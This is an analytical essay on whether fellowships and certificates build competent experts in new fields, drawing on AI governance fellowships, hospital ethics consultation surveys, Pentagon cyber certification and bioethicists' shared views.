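GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, about 220 for each fellowship place. The Institute for Law & AI, a smaller think tank, received 6,089 applications for its research fellowship that year, up from 638 in 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

These numbers overstate how many people are trying to enter the field. One person can apply to several programmes, or to the same programme more than once in a year, and AI tools have made applications easier to write. The odds are not necessarily getting worse, either. GovAI had about 270 applications per place in 2024, and the ratio improved because it added places faster than applications grew.

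Still, there are far fewer places than people who take an introductory course. GovAI's planned intake for 2026 and the latest cohort or target at IAPS, Horizon and TechCongress add up to roughly 200 places.

| Programme | Pay | Latest cohort or target |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $21,000 for three months in Washington | About 100 in 2026, in Washington and London |
| IAPS | $18,000 or $24,000 for three months | Up to 45 in spring 2027 |
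| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year | 35 in 2026 |
| TechCongress | Equivalent of $78,000 a year for early-career fellows | 15 in 2026 |

The shortage of experienced people is harder to measure, but changes in pay are some evidence of it. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists salaries for Horizon's 2026 cohort of $75,000 for junior fellows and $113,000 for fellows. For 2027, Horizon raised junior fellows' pay by 4% and fellows' pay by 15%. It also added the senior level and created the Rapid Response Fellowship for people who could be useful from their first day. Experienced people cost more in any field, but Horizon would have had little reason to raise their pay so much faster if plenty of them were applying at the old rate.

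Some of what people learn in government, such as how to get agencies to agree on a decision, is hard to teach in a fellowship. A new graduate may understand AI models better than a former intelligence analyst but cannot make up for the analyst's years of experience in this work. Several of the offices that host Rapid Response fellows also require a security clearance, and someone who already has one can start much sooner.

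Government hiring restricts how many people can stay after a fellowship. *One year in*, which We the Builders published jointly with Technologists for the Public Good and the Alliance of Civic Technologists, reports that nearly 325,000 federal employees left in the year after January 2025. The administration wanted a smaller workforce, so these departures did not necessarily create openings. Some of the people who left would also have supervised newcomers. A donor can pay for a fellow during a hiring freeze, but the office needs a vacancy and its own money to keep that person when the fellowship ends.

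Think tanks have found it easier to expand. GovAI grew from about 30 to 40 full-time staff during 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI grew from 20 to 28 and expected to grow by another 50% in 2026. If government doesn't create more permanent posts, many people who trained to work there will probably advise it from outside or work for AI companies instead.

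## Do fellowships and certificates produce competent experts?

Fellowships and certificates help people get jobs, but there is much less evidence that they make people good at those jobs. Programmes usually report how many alumni found work or how many candidates passed an exam. The fullest record of what happens afterwards comes from two surveys of hospital ethics consultants across the United States, conducted nearly two decades apart.

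### Four different measures

People who discuss training programmes often confuse four measures. Placement is whether graduates found a job in the field. A credential shows that someone met the issuer's requirements. Quality of work is how well the person does the job, for example whether a memo states the law correctly or an analyst spots an intruder. Outcomes are the effects on the public problem, such as fewer successful cyberattacks.

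Someone can do well on one measure and badly on another. A CyberCorps graduate may have a master's degree and a job at the National Security Agency and still miss the signs of a break-in. Another may do excellent work at an agency that is hacked because it never replaced its old computers.

New fields mostly report placements and credentials because these are easy to count. The National Science Foundation can count the CyberCorps graduates who found a qualifying job, but it would struggle to measure how well they defended their agencies. Judging the quality of work takes agreed standards and people qualified to apply them, and a young field may have neither. Outcomes have many causes and take years to appear, while funders and managers want results before the next budget.

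GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) found the same weakness in government programmes: 22 of 23 civilian agencies had initiatives to recruit, train or keep cyber staff, but the agencies had not evaluated the effectiveness of most of these initiatives. Nine agencies had looked at some aspects of costs, benefits or performance, and five had used assessments to justify expanding an initiative. Part of the problem was that officials could not see the data they needed.

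### Two surveys of hospital ethics

In ethics consultation, a committee, a small team or one person advises on a particular patient's case. The physician Ellen Fox led both national surveys of the practice. In the 1999–2000 survey, only 5% of the people doing this work had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. Another 41% had learned under the formal supervision of an experienced colleague, and 45% independently.

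Bioethicists called the results a "wake-up call" when Fox published them in 2007. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's professional association, responded with standards, an education guide and a code of ethics. Fox was more cautious. She told the Greenwall Foundation, for *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021), that it had been "premature to draw evaluative conclusions" because the field then had few standards for judging anyone.

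The follow-up, *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021), surveyed a random sample of 600 of the country's 4,687 general hospitals. It sampled large hospitals at a higher rate and weighted the answers to represent the whole country. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 hospitals (77%) responded. Most of the findings about how consultants work come from the 340 hospitals that had handled at least one case in the previous year.

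| | 1999–2000 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8.0% |
| Consultants who learned under formal supervision | 41% | 40.3% |
| Consultants who learned independently | 45% | 41.3% |
| People doing consultations nationwide | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Consultations a year nationwide | 35,000 | 68,000 |
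| Median consultations a year per service | 3 | 3 |
| Hospitals that formally evaluated their service | 28.0% | 19.1% |

Over two decades, the number of consultations rose by 94%, but consultants' education hardly changed despite new standards and guides. The increase from 5% to 8% was small enough to be due to chance, so Fox and colleagues treat the level as unchanged.

The 8% figure probably understates how often a trained person works on a case, because it averages across hospitals, giving one with a single case a year the same weight as one with a hundred. Hospitals with at least 500 beds had an average of 1.6 consultants with advanced training, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 at hospitals with fewer than 300 beds. Almost all the growth in consultations came from hospitals with at least 400 beds, so more of the work was happening at larger hospitals, which tended to have more trained consultants.

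The fall in formal evaluation is more worrying. None of the hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had a formal process, compared with about half of the major teaching hospitals. Some of the processes were rather weak. When hospitals described their process, a quarter mentioned only a review by the consultants themselves. About 14% brought in an outside ethics expert, and fewer than 8% surveyed the people who had taken part in a consultation.

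A lack of money does not fully explain this. Respondents at large hospitals often said their service needed more funding, but 71% of those at the smallest hospitals thought they had enough, and these hospitals did no formal evaluation. Fox and colleagues suggest that the improvement efforts mostly reached large teaching hospitals with ties to academic bioethics. Before the follow-up began, Fox had warned in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (2016) that the academics who dominate the field knew too little about the small hospitals they wanted to change.

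Some practices did improve. Consultants entered a detailed account in the patient's medical record in 52% of cases, up from 29%. But only 25% of services required someone to notify the patient or family before a consultation, down from 59%, and fewer consultants regularly spoke with patients or relatives one to one. All these figures come from one person at each hospital, who probably answered from memory and may not have known every colleague's qualifications.

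### Thirty cases in a decade

The median hospital with a consultation service handles three cases a year. About seven people share this work, and about four of them take part in a typical case, so if they take turns, each person sees roughly 17 cases in ten years. The median hospital with 500 or more beds handles 32 cases a year.

With so few cases, consultants at the smaller hospital have little chance to learn from practice. They would also find it hard to tell whether training had helped. Suppose all seven take a course halfway through the decade, and an expert judges that they handled nine of the 15 earlier cases well and 12 of the 15 later ones. The success rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but the difference is only three cases, which could easily be luck.

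Small hospitals could get round this problem by pooling their cases. Fox's plan for the follow-up included scoring 300 written consultation records from different hospitals with a standard method, but the 2021 article reported only survey answers. Scoring the records would have measured the quality of the work much more directly than asking about degrees, though a badly handled conversation can still be written up well.

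It is also unclear how much consultations help patients. After the first survey, the physician Howard Brody said that ethics committees "would not be approved" if they were a drug, according to Bioethics Today. However, a later systematic review, *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, found that users and providers largely reported benefits, though the studies' definitions of success varied considerably. Another review, *Clinical ethics consultations*, found that researchers mostly assessed quality by asking people how useful or satisfying a consultation had been. Those ratings may not reflect the quality of the advice, since a family may be satisfied because a consultant was kind, or dissatisfied because the consultant correctly told them something they didn't want to hear.

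Researchers can also assign cases to consultation at random, as in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*. But such a trial tests whether consultation is better than no consultation. To test whether training matters, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained consultants on similar cases.

### What the ethics certificate tests

ASBH first tried to assess consultants by having trained raters review portfolios of their consultations, as Relias Media's *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* describes. ASBH later introduced an exam, which is presumably much cheaper to run for thousands of people.

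To become a certified healthcare ethics consultant, a candidate needs a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years, and must pass a 110-question multiple-choice exam. The ethicist Trevor Bibler lists these requirements in Policywise's *What makes a ‘good’ clinical ethicist?* and notes that the exam tests what candidates know about ethics, not how well they apply it. Someone could pass and still communicate poorly or lack empathy. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* says the certificate endorses a person's knowledge and affirms "basic competence", which a hospital administrator could easily mistake for proof of skill. Bibler still supported the programme and planned to take the exam, hoping it would eventually include an assessment of practice.

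The 400-hour rule comes from a survey in which the average clinical ethicist spent about 100 hours a year on ethics work. Bibler objects that the requirement should depend on how long it takes to become good at the job. The rule also suits small hospitals poorly. A consultant at the median hospital who joined all 12 cases over four years would need to spend more than 33 hours on each one, or make up the hours with other ethics work.

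Certification has spread mainly among specialists. *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) reports that 779 people had the certificate by June 2023, about 3% of the 27,000 consultants estimated by Fox's team. In *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of 133 clinical ethicists, 29% had it.

The follow-up survey came too early to test certification. ASBH began taking applications in about 2018, and Fox's team finished collecting data that September, so hardly any of the consultants surveyed could have been certified. The disappointing results cover the period when the field relied mostly on voluntary standards and guides.

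Supporters expect certification to improve care. The physician Alexander Kon argues in *ASBH to Address Lack of National Standard for Ethics Consultation* that quality rose in medicine, nursing and pharmacy as those professions adopted standards and certification. That is plausible, but medicine also gained better drugs and equipment over the same period. Chris Feudtner, who chairs the certification commission, argues more modestly that hospitals are more willing to create paid ethics posts when a recognised credential exists. If so, certification could improve consultations by giving consultants more time for them, even if nobody learned anything from the exam. So far the rewards for consultants have been limited. In a 2022 survey of 134 certified consultants, about half said their employer had paid at least some of the fees, but only 10% had received a raise or promotion.

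### Compulsory certificates at the Pentagon

No one has to be certified to advise on a patient's care, but the US Defense Department made certificates compulsory for much of its cybersecurity work. Directive 8570.1 set the policy in 2004, and the manual that put it into practice, DoD's *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005), required security staff to obtain a certificate matched to the level of their job. They could not have privileged access to a system, which includes powers that ordinary users lack, until they met the training and certification rules. The manual covered about 80,000 department staff, according to Route Fifty's *Defense information assurance manual posted online* (2006), and also applied to contractors.

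Most of the certificates came from industry bodies. Candidates typically sat a written exam, and some certificates also required work experience. Relying on certificates made it easy for the department to check whether someone was qualified, but it gave staff a reason to choose whichever approved exam was easiest to pass.

Karen Evans and Franklin Reeder, two former federal technology officials, argued in *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity* (2010), a report for a commission at the Washington think tank CSIS, that existing certification created a "dangerously false sense of security". They wrote that employers were spending scarce money on credentials that did not demonstrably make people better at dealing with threats. In their view, the certificates also rewarded people for knowing how to document compliance with rules, when employers needed people who could prevent or stop attacks.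 Reeder wrote in FedTech (2014) that the early credentials had relied on tests of knowledge and "unmonitored experience".

Evans made a similar complaint about scholarships, telling SC Media that students did not necessarily learn what they would need on the job. In the later survey, however, most supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates above their colleagues, though the training may have improved by then.

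Evans and Reeder still wanted certificates, but with a demanding, supervised practical part. They compared cybersecurity to medicine in the 19th century, when many practitioners were self-taught and only some were competent. Dan Geer, another member of the commission, disliked certification but thought it was inevitable. In a 2010 mailing-list post (Geer, *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*), he explained that when demand for experts exceeds supply, the share of charlatans rises.

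Geer's point is the best argument for an imperfect certificate in a new field. An employer with no security staff can't easily tell a good applicant from a fraud, and a basic exam should screen out people who know almost nothing. But the National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity* warned that rigid requirements could also filter out self-taught hackers, some of whom were among the most effective workers. Its committee also worried that a standard might be out of date before everyone agreed on it, and that workers might stop learning once they were certified.

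The committee recommended making an occupation a formal profession only if its knowledge and duties were fairly stable and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. It found a widely accepted case for doing so in only one area, digital forensics for use in court, where law and procedure closely define the work.

### The Pentagon changed its rules

In February 2023, the Defense Department replaced its 2005 manual with the *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program*. Staff now have nine months to meet the basic requirement with a suitable degree, an approved training course or a certificate, though some existing employees can use their experience instead. Staff must also qualify on the job within 12 months, normally after a period of supervised work. Managers must take anyone who fails to qualify and has no waiver off cyber duties.

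This partly meets the critics' demands. A supervisor who watches someone deal with a real alert can see things that a written exam can't show, and the manual also allows practical tests in simulated networks. According to a description of the draft published by NIST, the US standards agency, the manual would move the department away from a "compliance-based approach". However, the quality of the new system depends on the supervisors, and an understaffed unit has an obvious reason to pass people. Contractors need only the basic qualification unless their contract requires more.

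The department and its critics disagreed mostly about what certificates should achieve. CSIS's criticism is expert opinion, presented as the consensus of its commission. A direct test would be to give certified and uncertified staff the same simulated attack and compare how quickly they find and stop it. The department could now do this fairly cheaply, using the practical tests its manual permits.

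### Credentials from older professions

Environmental policy could rely more on qualifications that already existed. The lawyers who sued polluters had passed the bar, and many of the scientists and engineers who joined the Environmental Protection Agency had degrees in established subjects. These qualifications showed competence in law or chemistry, though not in writing pollution rules.

The government relied on disclosure for environmental impact statements, requiring each one to list the people who prepared it. Opponents could point out that the preparers lacked relevant expertise, such as knowledge of rivers, or challenge the statement in court. Judges examined the finished statement, but they checked whether the agency had followed the law, a narrower question than whether its science was good. Hospital ethics consultants rarely face this kind of outside review.

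### What cyber officials wanted from experts

Another way to assess experts is to ask the people who use their advice. The research institute RTI interviewed 39 current and former federal officials in important cyber policy roles and 15 state officials in California and Washington. The Hewlett Foundation, which was spending $70 million over five years to build the field of cyber policy, paid for the study.

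According to RTI International's *Government cyber officials need more actionable data from researchers and policy experts*, officials wanted relevant, timely information they could act on, but often didn't get it from academics, whose work they found too theoretical and too slow to appear. They generally trusted academics and think tanks more than industry, because they considered them more independent, but industry was better at providing what they needed. State officials had even less to use, since there was very little research on state policy.

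In *Cyber Officials Need Help, But Are Experts Up to the Task?*, Rowe and Sugarman (2017) report that companies were useful to officials because they shared data the government could not otherwise obtain and estimated how a proposed rule would affect jobs. Companies also asked officials about their problems and came back with specific suggestions. One official estimated that for every 100 meeting requests from industry, there were ten from think tanks and advocacy groups and one from academia.

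The officials asked for briefs of one or two pages and said researchers should just phone them. But they were partly to blame for the gap, because they rarely publicised what they needed and sought advice from people they knew or from famous institutions such as Harvard and Brookings. A good researcher at a little-known university might never have reached them.

Officials may find a report useful because it supports a decision they have already made, so its usefulness to them doesn't establish its quality. The officials interviewed also knew that industry recommendations tended to serve companies' commercial interests. Even so, the interviews revealed a skill that degrees and exams largely miss. Someone can understand encryption well and still be unable to tell a busy official, in two pages, what to do about it. One official suggested that more outside experts spend time working in government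 to learn how it operates. That suggestion supports placement fellowships, but it isn't evidence that existing ones have worked.

### Has anyone tested AI governance fellows?

Certificates in AI governance have the same limitation as the older ones. The privacy association IAPP awards its certificate to people who pass an exam on how AI works, which laws and standards apply to it, and how organisations should manage its risks. This knowledge is useful to a privacy lawyer who has just started working on AI, but an exam can't show whether the lawyer would notice that a company's safety policy leaves out a serious danger, or persuade the company to fix it.

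The best-known fellowships mainly report where their alumni work. The placement rates that GovAI and Horizon publish do not measure how good the alumni's work is. A three-month fellowship usually ends with a paper that a panel could grade, but the grade would partly reflect the supervisor's help.

Some funders think careers are the better measure. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (Hazell, 2025), Julian Hazell, who worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, argued that such programmes bring good returns because a few months' salary is a small price for changing someone's career, and alumni often go on to train others. He mentions the numbers behind this view but gives none for what alumni achieved. He also credits a fellowship with launching his own career, so he knows the benefits first-hand but is hardly neutral.

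In the comments, Michael Dickens questioned whether Horizon was effective. Another commenter, who had recommended the programme to donors, replied that fellows' public writing was a poor guide, and that it was better to look at where they worked soon after the fellowship and judge subjectively how good they were. The commenter had made such a judgement and thought well of the fellows, but admitted having little evidence to share.

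There is good reason not to judge fellows by their public writing, since a congressional aide's best work may be a private memo or a clause in a bill, usually under someone else's name. A programme that counted publications might also push its fellows to write articles when their office needed them to answer voters' letters and negotiate with other staff. Unlike an exam result, a fellow's career shows that an employer who met them wanted to hire them.

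But employers can be wrong, especially in a field where few of them have the expertise to judge. A host office also risks little by accepting a fellow whose salary Horizon pays. An office that later keeps the fellow on its own budget, or asks for another fellow after working with the first, provides stronger evidence of competence.

Dickens worried that the fellows might not use their positions to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and you can't tell from a job title whether they do. He did not doubt their talent or Horizon's ability to place them. He also cited figures showing that 80% of alumni of MATS, a fellowship in technical AI safety research, were working on safety and 10% on making AI more capable. Another commenter, Holly Elmore, thought a programme that supplied staff to Anthropic might do more harm than good. The same placement can count as a success or a failure, depending on what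 someone wants the programme to achieve.

### A fairer test

GovAI and Horizon both give applicants a paid work test, so they already measure the quality of people's work before admitting them. They could set a similar task a year later, such as a two-page memo on a new bill, for former fellows and for applicants who narrowly missed a place. Experienced officials could mark the memos without knowing who wrote them. If the fellows did no better than the rejected applicants, the programme would mainly be selecting good people rather than improving them.

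GovAI rejects thousands of applications a year, so it should not have difficulty finding unsuccessful applicants for the comparison. It would probably have to pay them to take part, but that would cost little compared with a fellow's stipend. With only 81 fellows, as in 2025, the test would detect a large improvement more reliably than a small one. A memo also can't show whether someone is good at getting agencies to cooperate. A short survey of supervisors could partly assess that skill, particularly with questions about specific tasks.

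Linking a fellowship to better outcomes would be much harder. An AI law might pass because of a scandal or an election, and a fellow who stopped a bad clause might have no evidence of it. For most programmes, measuring the quality of fellows' work fairly is a more realistic goal.

### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

Even a good test of competence goes out of date quickly in a fast-moving field. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Humans could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model achieved that score with a setup adapted for OpenAI's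 models, and scored 70.3% with the standard one.

A fellow who trained in early 2026 and told a senator that AI could not do such tasks would have been right in March but wrong before the end of the year. By comparison, the Defense Department's 2023 manual accepts a degree or training course from the past five years, or an older one if the person has kept working in the field. It also requires at least 20 hours of further learning each year. Twenty hours might be enough to keep up with changes in network security, but it seems very little for someone who advises on the abilities of new AI models.

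Other knowledge lasts longer, such as how Congress passes a budget, how an agency writes a rule, and the basic principles of a fair experiment. The National Academies suggested that certificates focus on fundamental concepts and require renewal. In AI governance, exams would then have fewer questions about what the latest models can do and more about how to judge claims about them. The answer to a March exam question about the best score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been out of date by November, but it would still have been worth asking why one model might score 100% on one setup and 70.3% on another.

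## Do the experts in a new field come to think alike?

Experts in a new field do come to think alike on some questions, usually without anyone planning it. In a 2024 survey of American bioethicists, 87% described themselves as liberal. Several of the largest environmental groups backed the same plan for cutting carbon emissions, and the plan failed in Congress in 2010. These facts alone don't prove groupthink.

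### How agreement builds up

A new field has few formal ways to find people, so its members often recruit people they know. The cyber officials RTI interviewed similarly looked to acquaintances and famous institutions for advice. Newcomers then take the same first course or read the same textbook, and learn which questions matter before they meet anyone who would ask different ones. If a few employers dominate, as the National Security Agency did for CyberCorps graduates, people also learn what those employers reward.

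Small preferences add up over several stages of selection. Suppose half of the people interested in a field hold some opinion, and they are one and a half times as likely as the others to get through each of three stages: a course, a fellowship and a first job. The share of those remaining who hold the opinion rises to 60% after the course, 69% after the fellowship and 77% after the first job. This can happen without anyone being hostile to the other side, and someone who checked only one stage could easily attribute the difference to chance.

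### Telling groupthink from good reasons

The clearest sign of groupthink is a penalty for dissent. The EPA openly penalized staff by putting them on leave for signing a public letter, but they had disagreed with the administration, not with fellow experts. People who disagree with others in their field are more likely to get a lukewarm reference or not be invited to something. Outsiders rarely see these penalties, and cautious people avoid them by keeping quiet.

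Another sign is that experts ignore evidence against their view. A fair critic has to show that the evidence was available at the time, because almost any failed plan looks foolish afterwards.

It is also suspicious if people's views depend on how they entered the field rather than on the arguments they have heard. Agreement is more convincing when people with different training, employers and politics reach it independently. A published consensus can make a group look more united than it is. For example, the CSIS commission on cybersecurity called for better certificates, but one of its members, Dan Geer, disliked certification altogether.

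### What American bioethicists believe

In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert, Orszag and colleagues (2024) reported the results of the Views in Bioethics Survey. They tried to reach everyone who had presented at the 2021 or 2022 annual conference of ASBH, the field's professional association, or was affiliated with an American bioethics training programme. Of the 1,713 people they contacted, 824 (48%) completed the survey.

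The respondents came from a narrow part of American society. The journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports that 81% were white and 61% had a parent with a degree beyond college. Only 9% called themselves moderate and 4.5% conservative. About 25% of Americans consider themselves liberal, according to Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Emily Largent and Govind Persad*. Nonresponse can't fully explain why the share was higher among respondents, because liberals would make up about 42% of everyone contacted even if no one who didn't reply was liberal. This assumes that all 824 respondents answered the question about politics.

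Of the bioethicists, 87% thought abortion permissible, and 41% chose the most permissive answer available. *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (Gregg, 2024) reports that 7% of the public call abortion always morally acceptable and another 24% accept it in most cases. Because the two groups chose from different answers, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The bioethicists were stricter about paying people for organs such as kidneys, which 15% found permissible, compared with about half of the public.

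Shared politics doesn't explain all of this. Payment for organs is not an obviously partisan question, and on assisted dying this very liberal group held views close to the public's. In the survey, 59% of respondents thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their lives, and Bioethics Today's *The Future of Bioethics* reports 54% for the public.

Bioethicists also disagree with one another. A second paper from the survey, *Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research*, found respondents split over whether medical trials in poor countries may give patients only the local standard of care, and over limits on pregnant women taking part in research. But it found broad opposition to publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic.

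Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, found even sharper splits in a separate survey answered by 200 authors, editors and board members of academic journals, probably including some outside the United States. Most (77.5%) agreed that abortion is permissible. On whether doctors should be allowed to give puberty blockers to children with gender dysphoria, 35% agreed, 33.5% disagreed and the rest could not say. Such an even split on such a political question would be surprising if the field punished dissent severely, although people may say things in a survey that they would not say at a conference.

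### Did they arrive with these views?

Pierson told Kusterbeck that the gap between bioethicists' views and the public's had several possible explanations. For example, years of reading and thinking may have changed bioethicists' minds, or the field may attract people who already held these views. Respondents answered the survey only once, in the middle of their careers, so the results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

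The answers on religion suggest that bioethicists' overall views on questions such as abortion depend heavily on who joins the field. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 60.5% of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. On voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%. If the field were half theists and half atheists with these views, about 35% of it would oppose abortion, up from the 20.5% who did. Religious belief can be a person's reason for a moral view as well as part of their background, so these differences don't prove groupthink.

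Money affects that too. Pierson and Gibert point out that some one-year master's degrees in bioethics cost nearly $100,000, and these degrees don't guarantee a job.

### Who was missing from the survey?

Toby Schonfeld, the president of ASBH, was "largely unsurprised" by the results. In Schonfeld (2024), *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, she recalled that some people complain after every annual conference about hearing the same old things in the same old ways. But she doubted that the survey represented the field, because it mostly reached academics, and tens of thousands of people do ethics work in American hospitals. She wrote that their views may or may not be more varied and closer to the public's.

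Lo (2024), in *Does It Matter That Surveyed Bioethicists Are Not Similar to Patients...*, pointed out that an ethicist at a Catholic hospital or a Muslim college, for instance, would have been eligible only by speaking at the conference or having a link to a listed training programme. Lo therefore expects the survey to have underestimated strong opposition to abortion and assisted dying. Ellen Fox, who led the two national surveys of hospital ethics consultants, also co-wrote a critique of the sample (Fox and Wasserman 2024, *Coverage Error and Generalizability*).

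Pierson defends the narrower sample on practical grounds. She had once tried to survey a profession through LinkedIn and found it impossible because contact details were missing and people ignored messages. A broader sample would have included more kinds of bioethicist but probably drawn far fewer replies. The survey is therefore good evidence about academic bioethicists, who write much of the research and teach the students, but weak evidence about the people who advise on cases in small hospitals.

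### Should experts agree with the public?

Several commentators thought that matching public opinion was the wrong goal. Lee (2024), writing in *What and For Whom Is Bioethics?* as president of the association of bioethics programme directors, said bioethicists should clarify values and reason about them, not mirror popular views. She was more worried that the field ignores the experience of marginalised people. Gregg argued that bioethicists can look at moral questions more objectively than an "untutored public" because they have studied ethical theory and the medical facts.

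Training may well improve people's arguments, but the split along religious lines counts against Gregg's stronger claim. Theists and atheists who publish in the same journals still disagree almost completely about euthanasia. If expertise made people objective about such questions, it should have brought them closer together.

Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, take a middle position. They are not surprised that people who study ethics for years come to differ from those who discuss it occasionally, but they warn that academics may start to moralise and that some common opinions could become taboo. The conservative Christian critic Cranston (2024), in *At the Table or On the Menu*, thought the survey confirmed his worst suspicions about how far left the field had moved.

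How much the gap matters depends on what the expert is doing. People can ignore a philosopher who defends an unpopular view in a journal, but Emily Largent, who co-wrote the survey, said on the podcast that it's different when a bioethicist advises a family about life support or helps to write a policy. Her co-author Govind Persad added that some views should be rarer among experts than among the public. About 10% of the public tell pollsters that the earth is flat, for example, and that share would be too high among bioethicists. It's hard to decide which moral views, if any, should also be rarer among experts.

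Some members of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) want it to take official positions, and regard its neutrality as morally reprehensible. Schonfeld refuses, because people who wanted to challenge an official position would no longer have equal standing to speak. That seems right for a professional association, because a young member who disagreed with an official position on abortion would conclude that the argument was over, even if nobody ever punished dissenters.

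### How four principles became the standard

Bioethicists also came to share a method. In their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress organised the subject around four principles: respect for autonomy (letting patients make their own decisions), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (distributing benefits and burdens fairly).

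The book came out just as medical schools began to require ethics courses and needed something to teach from. Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says that the first hospital ethics committee members and then generations of medical students learned to think in its terms. A reviewer acknowledged in First Things' *A Matter of Principles?* that the approach was also easy to teach.

In *A Critical History of Bioethics*, Evans (2022) gives more of the credit to government. The 1974 law that created the first national bioethics commission required it to identify the basic principles behind ethical research. The commission's *Belmont Report* named three, which Beauchamp and Childress's textbook expanded to four. Officials liked a short list of principles supposedly shared by everyone because it let them make decisions without seeming to impose their own morals. The theologians had wanted to debate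 what medicine should be for. Evans argues that once the principles had settled the goals, that debate had no place in reviewing research, and the theologians left.

The two explanations are compatible, since Baker's accounts for the use of the four principles in the classroom and Evans's for their use by the review boards that approve experiments. Neither requires anyone to have compared the principles with the alternatives and found them better. Evans also describes how a field can become uniform because dissenters lose interest in the available work, without anyone expelling them.

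### The philosophers' objection

The best-known critics are the philosophers Bernard Gert and K. Danner Clouser, who coined the word "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism. The psychiatrist Charles Culver later joined them. Annoni (2026) sets out their case in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*.

Critics of Beauchamp and Childress argue that a principle in a full moral theory is shorthand for a larger system. A utilitarian who isn't sure how to apply the principle of utility can go back to the theory behind it. Beauchamp and Childress took ideas from several theories that contradict one another, so there is no single theory to go back to when their principles conflict. Suppose a doctor is considering whether to hide a frightening diagnosis. Autonomy is a reason to tell the patient, while beneficence may be a reason to wait. Beauchamp and Childress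 would have the doctor "specify" the principles, or spell out what they require in this situation, and then weigh them. But two doctors could do this conscientiously and reach opposite answers. The critics conclude that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed".

Their alternative has two steps. The doctor first describes the case using only morally relevant facts that anyone could understand. The doctor then asks what would happen if everybody knew that such behaviour was allowed. If patients knew that doctors were allowed to hide bad news, they would have reason to doubt good news too, which is a strong reason against hiding bad news.

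Beauchamp and Childress conceded that they had no general moral theory and said they had never meant to offer one. In their view, doctors bring laws, professional rules, widely shared moral norms and their own intuitions to the four principles, and adjust all of these until they fit together. Critics also objected that helping others is an ideal, not a duty. Beauchamp and Childress answered that Gert, one of those critics, accepted a duty to help when a child collapses in your arms.

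Annoni thinks this explains where the principles get their content, but not why anyone should trust it. If doctors decide among themselves what "justice" requires, they may settle on a meaning that suits doctors. Annoni also faults the critics, because health workers have special duties that ordinary morality alone can't supply. The first objection, about impartiality, seems stronger. It is also a worry about groupthink, since a profession can adjust its views until they fit together without hearing from the patients affected.

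Still, Beauchamp and Childress revised their book for decades in response to critics, and in the fourth edition (1994) they adopted a version of Gert's central idea, a morality common to everyone. The historian Baker now denies that such a common morality exists, and *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021) replies to him too. So the four principles probably dominate more because of good timing and convenience than because of pressure on people who disagreed.

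### Cap-and-trade before 2010

Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell, so that the cuts happen where they are cheapest. During the 2000s this became the main goal of the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large corporations with the Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and other groups. The groups expected the companies to bring in Republican votes, which they needed because Democrats from fossil-fuel states tended to oppose limits on carbon (Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013)). The votes didn't come, and the legislation failed in 2010.

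The political scientist Theda Skocpol wrote the best-known account of the failure (Skocpol 2013, *Naming the Problem*). In a passage quoted by DeSmog, she argued that the funders, experts, environmentalists and business leaders behind the plan were "not noticing the overall shifts in American politics". Republican politicians were moving sharply to the right, and friendly executives could no longer win their votes. Supporters of health care reform had meanwhile built a large network of local groups, and their bill passed.

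Skocpol's critics gave other reasons for the climate bill's failure. Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund and Dan Lashof of NRDC complained that President Obama had put health care first, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013). Others pointed to the weak economy. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* replied that Skocpol was wrong to treat USCAP as central to the failure. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* was more sympathetic, and noted that if the green groups didn't understand the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that rose in those years, neither did many others. Skocpol objected that a newspaper headline had made her report sound like an attack on environmentalists, when she had named Republican extremism as the main problem (Grist's *Learning from the cap and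 trade debate*).

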